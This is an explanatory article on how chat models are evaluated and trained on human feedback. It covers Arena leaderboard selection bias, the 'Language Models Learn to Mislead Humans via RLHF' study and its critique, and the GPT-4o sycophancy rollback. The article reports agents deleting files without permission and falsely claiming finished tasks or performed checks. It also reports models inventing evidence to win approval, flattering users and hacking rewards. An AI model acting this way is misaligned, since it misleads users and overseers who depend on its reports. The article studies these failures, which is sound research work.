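*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared later that month, showed that private testing went well beyond one model. The researchers combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that developers could test several versions on Arena under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. In the first three months of 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Private testing was common overall. In April 2025, Arena itself counted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside just over 400 public models.

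The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the thirteen worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models compete on Arena with those of Meta, Google and OpenAI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their own models, Aya Expanse, less often than proprietary ones.

Their argument about selection follows from the noise in the scores, so it holds whether or not one trusts them. Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates a model's quality, just as it does when developers choose among checkpoints. If the versions are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score exceeds the true one by an average of 1.5 standard deviations for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The rough formula for the noise given above converts these to the following overstatements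 in rating points.

| Votes per version | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A company that tested 27 identical models, with 1,000 votes each, and published only the highest score could expect that score to be 22 points too high. A 22-point lead means winning 53% of votes, which is a small difference for a user but can move a model up several places on the leaderboard.

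The researchers tried this on Arena itself by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since a 17-point gap is only slightly larger than one would expect between two copies with intervals that wide. But the objection doesn't answer the argument that a developer who sees both scores can publish the one that came out higher by chance.

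LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. The preprint reports in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena points out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, and ties, which make votes less noisy, could explain the remaining difference.

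LMArena adds that the bias shrinks as new people vote on the released model. It shrinks more slowly when more of the early votes still count. If a developer picks the best of 27 equally good versions after 2,000 votes each, its score is about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes on that version halve the error, and 18,000 more reduce it to under 2 points. The score is least reliable in the first days after a release, when it gets the most attention.

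Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer selects for quality as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 11. The winner's measured score will then be about 46 points above the average version's. Of these, 35 points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters and 11 are luck. Selection therefore raises approval, and most of the gain would persist in new Arena votes.

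Luck also has too small an effect to explain the thirty-place gap between the two Llama 4 Mavericks. In the Aya tests, neighbouring models were about 4 points apart. If the spacing is similar higher up, thirty places span well over 100 points, several times the gain from picking the luckiest of 27 versions. Most of the gap must have come from differences in the two models' answers.

The organisers denied favouring large companies. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it does not address the main problem. Publishing only that score creates the bias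 if a company releases whichever version scored best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised a smaller change. If a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, its model's score is provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release.

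### Training on Arena data

Private tests also give developers data. A company that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%.

The two sides disagreed about how much went to open models, largely because they counted different things. LMArena criticised a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only models with a fully open-source licence. Adding models with public weights but more restrictive licences brings the share in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to 38.6%.

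Old prompts are useful because some are submitted again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close paraphrases. To find out how much a developer could gain from such data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters for the same number of training steps. The copies differed only in the share of their training examples that came from Arena, with the rest drawn from Cohere's own instruction data. The researchers then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

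| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and suggest that leaderboard improvements may be due to overfitting.

The results support the first half of that claim better than the second. GPT-4o chose the winners, so the experiment contains no human votes, as LMArena objected. The researchers anticipated this objection by noting that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation was measured across different models, not versions of the same one.

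MMLU is also the wrong test of broader gains in chat quality, since practice with visitors' requests shouldn't be expected to teach a model more chemistry. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the difference between 66.5 and 65.9 could be chance. The score also didn't fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose. The third copy's small loss is notable because it saw less than a third as much of the other instruction data, which included mathematics and code.

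More basically, RLHF is partly meant to teach a model what users want, and Arena's visitors are users. The gain would be overfitting only if it disappeared with other users. Researchers could test this by having people compare the first and third copies on prompts from another source, such as a company's customer service. If the third copy won 65% of comparisons on Arena's prompts but 50% on the company's, its advantage would be confined to Arena. If it won 62% on the company's prompts, it would have learned something general about good answers from the Arena data.

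The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure what training on the votes would add. Arena later tried this with image generators, and in October 2026 it reported on training with 5 million of its visitors' votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. The training raised one open model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. People judge the images for that leaderboard, so at least for images, training on Arena's votes can raise approval among Arena's voters.

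### Style control and factual errors

If voters like long, heavily formatted answers, a developer can gain votes through style alone. Arena's organisers introduced a correction, style control, in August 2024. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the Bradley-Terry model can take additional features into account. The extended formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

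where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $z_k$ measures how far their two answers differ in one feature of style, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the votes. The original features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone, which estimates how they would do if their answers were equally long and equally formatted.

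Suppose model A usually writes twice as much as model B, and the extra length adds 0.2 to the sum inside the brackets. That 0.2 equals 35 points on Arena's scale. If A leads B by 35 points in the ordinary ranking, style control gives them equal scores.

The correction changed the order near the top. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

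As on AlpacaEval, the correction removes the effect of length whether or not the extra text helps readers. It also adjusts only for the style features it includes. The original four did not include emoticons, which were frequent in the experimental Maverick's answers.

Arena now says that rewarding style is acceptable in itself, and that it worries more about stylish answers that hide errors. In July 2026 it added an optional ranking that accounts for factual errors. For a random sample of battles, a program extracts each claim that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that it is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. The ranking combines these results with the human votes, giving factuality a weight of 25% by default.

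The checks covered more than 2 million claims. In ordinary text battles, 87% of claims were true and answers contained five claims on average, which works out to about 0.65 false claims per answer. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' human preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as factuality is given more weight. Preference scores had been rising for nearly all providers, but OpenAI was the only one whose flagship models also steadily became more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's flagship models had stayed about the same for a year.

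This is direct evidence, from real users' prompts, that approval can rise without a matching gain in correctness. It is limited as evidence about RLHF. The models differ in far more than their feedback training, and the correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show how often voters pick the less accurate of two answers. A cautious model that makes few claims also scores well on factuality while voters find it unhelpful, which weakens the correlation even though nobody has been misled. The checks can also penalise trivial errors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the verification "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find most useful.

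### Arena in 2026

Arena became a company in 2025 and that September began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses models' performance for AI developers and other companies. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

Arena therefore ranks some of its own customers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. In December 2025, it released the code that calculates its leaderboards. Outsiders can use the code to check the calculation on published votes, but they can't use it to find out which private versions a company tested before a release.

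Some scores on the site no longer come from votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which are automatic estimates for models that don't yet have enough votes. These estimates could bring back the problems of LLM judges, which prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, according to research Arena published in September.

Votes are also harder to collect for agents, which carry out whole jobs rather than answer a question. In one week of 2026, visitors gave Arena's agents 160,480 tasks, such as writing code, research and planning. Comparing two finished software projects takes much longer than comparing two paragraphs. Arena (2026) therefore dropped pairwise votes for its agent leaderboard, which it launched in June. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records how the session goes. With $K$ models and an outcome $Y$, the effect of model $m$ is

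$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[Y \mid k]$$

or the model's average outcome minus the average over all models. If users mark 70% of one model's tasks as successful and the average across models is 62%, its effect is 8 points. Because chance decides who gets which model, a model can't look good just by attracting easier tasks.

The first version of the leaderboard averaged five such outcomes. Three depend on the user's reaction: whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, and whether the user accepts the agent's corrections. The other two come from the computer the agent works on: how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command and how often it calls a tool that doesn't exist.

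Users can only react to what they notice. Arena found that agents usually cover all parts of a request but sometimes leave a part unfinished and present the result as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who believes the agent may well press the approve button, which counts the false claim as a success.

In October 2026, Arena published a separate measure of such behaviour, the Alignment Index, based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, the index covers actions the user didn't ask for, misattributed statements or facts, and false claims of having finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Newer generations of models did better than older ones, but Arena still found some leading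 models deleting files without permission or reporting checks they had never performed.

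## The QuALITY experiment and its failed replication: approval against correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback training itself makes people approve of more wrong answers, which Arena's factuality ranking can't show. The study had people judge the same model's answers before and after RLHF, then checked their verdicts against an answer key. Approval rose, but correctness did not. Three other researchers later found faults in the training that change what the result means.

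### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is the automatic stand-in for human verdicts that the algorithm maximises. Over-optimisation often produces answers that people reject as soon as they read them. Wen and colleagues were looking for a worse case, in which the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judgement, so a model that exploits them also gets people's approval.

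The reading task comes from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picks an option and argues for it. The answer key comes from three to five people who had no time limit. In the other task, APPS, the model writes short programs. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

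For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 examples and then trained it with PPO in two separate runs. One used a general reward model built from about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The other used a task-specific reward model built from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.

They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

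Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question with the passage on screen, which was enough time to search it but not to read all 5,000 tokens, which takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who were careless or too inaccurate in a trial round, so those who remained were probably harder to fool than average.

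### Where the extra approval came from

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses these results, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. The table shows how people's verdicts changed.

| Task and training reward | Gain in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
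| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators called correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so that the two rates would cover the same questions.

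The first two columns are enough to work out which answers gained the approval. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, $b$ the share that are right and approved, and $c$ the share that are right. The approval rate is $A = a + b$. Evaluators err when they approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, so the error rate is $E = a + (c - b)$. Adding the two gives

$$a = \frac{A + E - c}{2}$$

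With the general reward model, approval ($A$) rose by 9.4 points, evaluator error ($E$) rose by 7.4 and correctness ($c$) fell by 1.8. Approved wrong answers ($a$) therefore rose by 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in approval. If correctness stayed exactly level in the other two runs, nearly all of the gain in approval for the programs also came from wrong ones, and with the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8.

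Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If each answer got a single verdict, the standard error is about 5 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. A few gullible evaluators don't explain the increases either, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two QuALITY runs. The evidence from programming is weaker. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after PPO, but the average increase is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

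The readers weren't good at the task even before PPO. They were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between two options. After PPO with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. The comparison with guessing is rough because the researchers counted "not sure" as disapproval.

The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers earned twice as much for a correct verdict and used the full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) also suggests that evaluators are probably limited by difficulty rather than motivation. Its participants, who corrected AI-suggested entries from data tables, caught only about 77% of the errors in which the suggested figure came from the wrong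 year or category in the table.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before PPO, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but afterwards they looked authoritative. In one case, the evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because the trained model supported it with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy.

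The earlier version also contradicted itself, starting with an argument for one option and ending with an argument for the other. The trained version argued for one option throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

Before PPO, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After PPO, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests and still fail most of the full set. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before PPO passed 58.1% of the full test set and the one written after passed 32.6%. The evaluator found the fault in the first by reading its clear code, but the second passed all three of the evaluator's tests.

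The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because PPO rewarded programs for passing a few simple tests and the evaluators then checked them with a few simple tests. The training used no human judgments, so the result supports a narrower claim than one about RLHF. It shows what can happen when a reward is as shallow as people's own checks.

As a control, the researchers also trained models on the true reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, training had improved the models' choice of answer but not their arguments for it, and many evaluators said they were unsure. Approval can therefore rise less than correctness as well as more. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found something similar in school mathematics,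 where training a model only to get the answer right can make its solutions harder to check. To address this, they trained the model to produce correct solutions that a small verifier model accepts. People with limited time then judged its solutions more accurately.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers from the model's internal activations. The method had almost perfectly detected faults that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model (AUROC 0.993), but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. The method can't work if a model's activations don't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

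### Training on a tenth of the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment. They reran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original result, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

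The code turned out to cut each story to about its first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories and decide whether the shortened one still gave enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. Its judgement is fairly credible, because it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

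The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it couldn't check a quotation or a fact. A model in this position can't learn to be right more often, because it lacks the text, and it isn't penalized for inventing evidence. The task also required a choice, so the model couldn't earn a reward by admitting that it didn't know.

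The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The code cut prompts at 384 tokens, which removed part of the problem description in about 30% of cases (the critique's summary gives 35%). It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. The critics wrote that they would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

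They then fixed the reading experiment for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and switched to Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 couldn't take an input that long. They also had the model reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while the original training had ended at about 50%.

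Their appendix gives the same rise as 36% to 70%. The 36% is well below what guessing would score, probably because many answers early in training ran out of space before reaching a verdict. If so, part of that rise comes from the model learning to finish its answers, and the 23-point gain is the better estimate of what it learnt about the stories.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original experiment, even though neither the model nor the reward model had the full text. The new base model or the new prompts must have removed that decline, and the researchers didn't test which. This conflicts with their summary's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the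 original pattern.

Accuracy that stays near chance is compatible with the original result, because Wen and colleagues reported a large rise in approval with hardly any change in correctness. The replication by Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so it could not show whether the arguments had become more persuasive. It also tested only one of the three original settings, on a small academic budget, and a single run took about three days on eight A100 processors.

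Even the repaired model gives a wrong answer 28% of the time, and those answers might have become more convincing. If they did so by as much as in the original experiment, people would approve 70.2% of wrong answers after PPO, up from 46.7% before. But the share of answers that are wrong also falls, from 51% to 28%, so people would accept slightly fewer errors overall, with wrong but approved answers falling from 24% of all answers to 20%.

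### The original team's reply

The original team replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed supervision. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that while the leading laboratories may have the computing power to train on long texts, many other companies may not. They had withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators with limited time can't check every answer against a long article.

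The last point is a good one. Readers who had the passage were wrong about 42% of the time before PPO began, so a reward model without it is a crude but not absurd substitute for a hurried reader. But in the earlier debate experiments the team cites, judges who couldn't see the text had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

The defence of truncation is weaker. Cutting the story for the model removes its chance of answering correctly, which the experiment was supposed to leave open as an alternative to persuasion. It also doesn't imitate any limit on evaluators. A company limited to 482 tokens would do better to train on short texts.

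The reply also fits poorly with the 2024 paper, which presents the effect as something that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, so a careful reader could have noticed the omission. But Wen and colleagues never discuss its consequences.

The critique doesn't invalidate the human verdicts. People approved 70% of the wrong answers after PPO, up from 47% before it, which shows that PPO can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when neither the model nor the judge can check the facts. But these verdicts don't tell us how large the effect is when a developer gives both of them the text, as is usual, and the repaired run suggests that correctness would then rise substantially. Citing the 24-point increase in false positives as the effect of RLHF in general is therefore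 a mistake.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say misleading behavior has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and question only how much of it occurs when paid annotators give the feedback. Other evidence is similarly hard to attribute to RLHF. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models, but size, training data and several kinds of tuning changed together within them.

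### When only the evaluator lacks the facts

A model can have an incentive to mislead even when it knows the correct answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves mathematically that RLHF can reward deception when evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI system manages someone's money and reports gains that don't exist.

Suppose a shopping assistant can see that one television in ten has the feature a customer wants. Customers who can't check approve of a confident "yes" 80% of the time and an honest "no" 30% of the time. Saying "yes" about every television therefore gets 80% approval, no matter how few have the feature. If customers instead learn the truth before they rate, and approve of a true "yes" 80% of the time and a false one never, always saying "yes" gets 8% approval, less than answering honestly.

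*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly this situation with people. The assistant sees a table of three products' features, which the customer can learn about only by asking. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on ratings made straight after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF, and another on ratings made after the rater had learnt how the purchase turned out. Each of 200 participants then shopped with one of the two assistants and rated it before and after learning whether the product met their requirement.

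True utility here is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that meets it, true utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

| Trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating once the outcome is known | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings given with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

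Participants liked the two assistants equally well at the end of the conversation, even though one helped customers and the other left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, participants' first rating did not correlate significantly with the value they got.

This is the best evidence from human evaluators that missing information makes approval diverge from correctness, because both assistants had the facts and only the information behind the ratings differed. But the training ratings came from a larger Llama model that played the customer. The human study also didn't include the model from before training, so it doesn't measure what RLHF changed. In the simulated version of the test, satisfaction rose and true utility fell as training on immediate ratings continued. The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, and the model was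 rewarded only for pleasing a customer who couldn't check its claims.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, looked more closely at what the assistant told its customers. They told the assistant that the cheapest product had the requested feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. They then used an LLM judge to classify the assistant's claims.

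| What the assistant was told | Claimed the feature before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks it | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The increase is largest in the middle row, which resembles the QuALITY experiment, where the model mostly lacked the information. But the false claims also became nearly six times as common when the model had been told the truth. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts and had only stopped reporting them. They base this on the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same products.

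It is less clear whether such habits spread beyond the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding hallucination fell from 0.44 to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 0.685 to 0.700.

### When the judge has the facts but not the ability

An evaluator may also have all the relevant text and still be unable to judge it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using difficult mathematics problems and a newer model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. No people took part, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was given the whole problem and solution.

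Accuracy first rose to a peak of 72.6%. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. The decline was faster with a weaker judge. Nobody had withheld anything from the model or the judge, so reward can rise while accuracy falls even without the faults that Chandna and colleagues found. This model did improve at first, though, while the model in the QuALITY experiment never became more accurate.

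Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the same model to also act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

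## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: better user ratings, then withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users liked it in a live test. The company withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The approval came from ordinary users, whereas in the QuALITY experiment it came from paid evaluators on a staged task. OpenAI also used some of the users' feedback in training.

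### What changed in training and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update included changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

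Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

A small change in the weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The honest answer leads by 0.2 points when the weights are 80% and 20%, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points when they are 70% and 30%.

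OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good. The A/B test also looked good. In it, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI measured their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

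The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

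The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. But the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept the March version because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

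In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to block releases for bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

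### Users' thumbs and trained raters' comparisons

The average user in the A/B test liked the update, but some expert testers did not, nor did the users who complained after the release. These reactions are compatible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only 1% of them hated the new version, that was 5 million people. Flattery is also easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else. A user may believe the model when it calls their business plan brilliant, until they see it praise the soggy cereal cafe.

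A thumbs-up is also different evidence from the rankings that OpenAI's contractors made for InstructGPT, under written instructions and usually for other people's prompts. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer has no instructions, is usually reacting to that answer alone, and has chosen to respond when most people don't. The user also has a personal stake in the answer, especially when it concerns their own plans or conduct, so they can better judge whether it met their need but are worse at judging whether they deserved any praise it gave them.

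### Why training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the standard RLHF objective. For a given prompt, perfect training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t\, r}\big]}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

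Here $\beta$ is the price of drift, as before, so $t$ measures how hard the training pushes. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The share of agreeing answers after training is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\, e^{t r}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t r}\big]}$$

If $t$ is small, $e^{tr}$ is roughly $1 + tr$. Substituting this above and below the line, and dropping terms in $t^2$, gives

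$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] + t\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g r]}{1 + t\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] + t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big)$$

The expression in the last brackets is the covariance of $g$ and $r$. Under light training, a behaviour therefore becomes more common if it correlates positively with reward among the answers the starting model already gives. If a share $p$ of those answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the average reward of agreeing answers minus $p(1-p)$ times the average reward of correcting ones.

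Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. Muscle does not turn into fat. In this example, the starting model gives each of four answers 25% of the time, and each answer receives the invented reward shown below.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, $\beta = 10$ | After, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with praise for the user's insight | 2 | 25% | 27.6% | 53.4% |
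| Yes | 1 | 25% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| No, with an explanation | 1 | 25% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| No | 0 | 25% | 22.6% | 7.2% |
| **Share that agree with the user** | | **50%** | **52.5%** | **73.1%** |

The agreeing answers have an average reward of 1.5 and the correcting ones 0.5. With $\beta = 10$, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1 × 0.25 × 1, or 2.5 percentage points, which matches the table. With $\beta = 1$, it predicts 25 points, slightly more than the actual 23.1.

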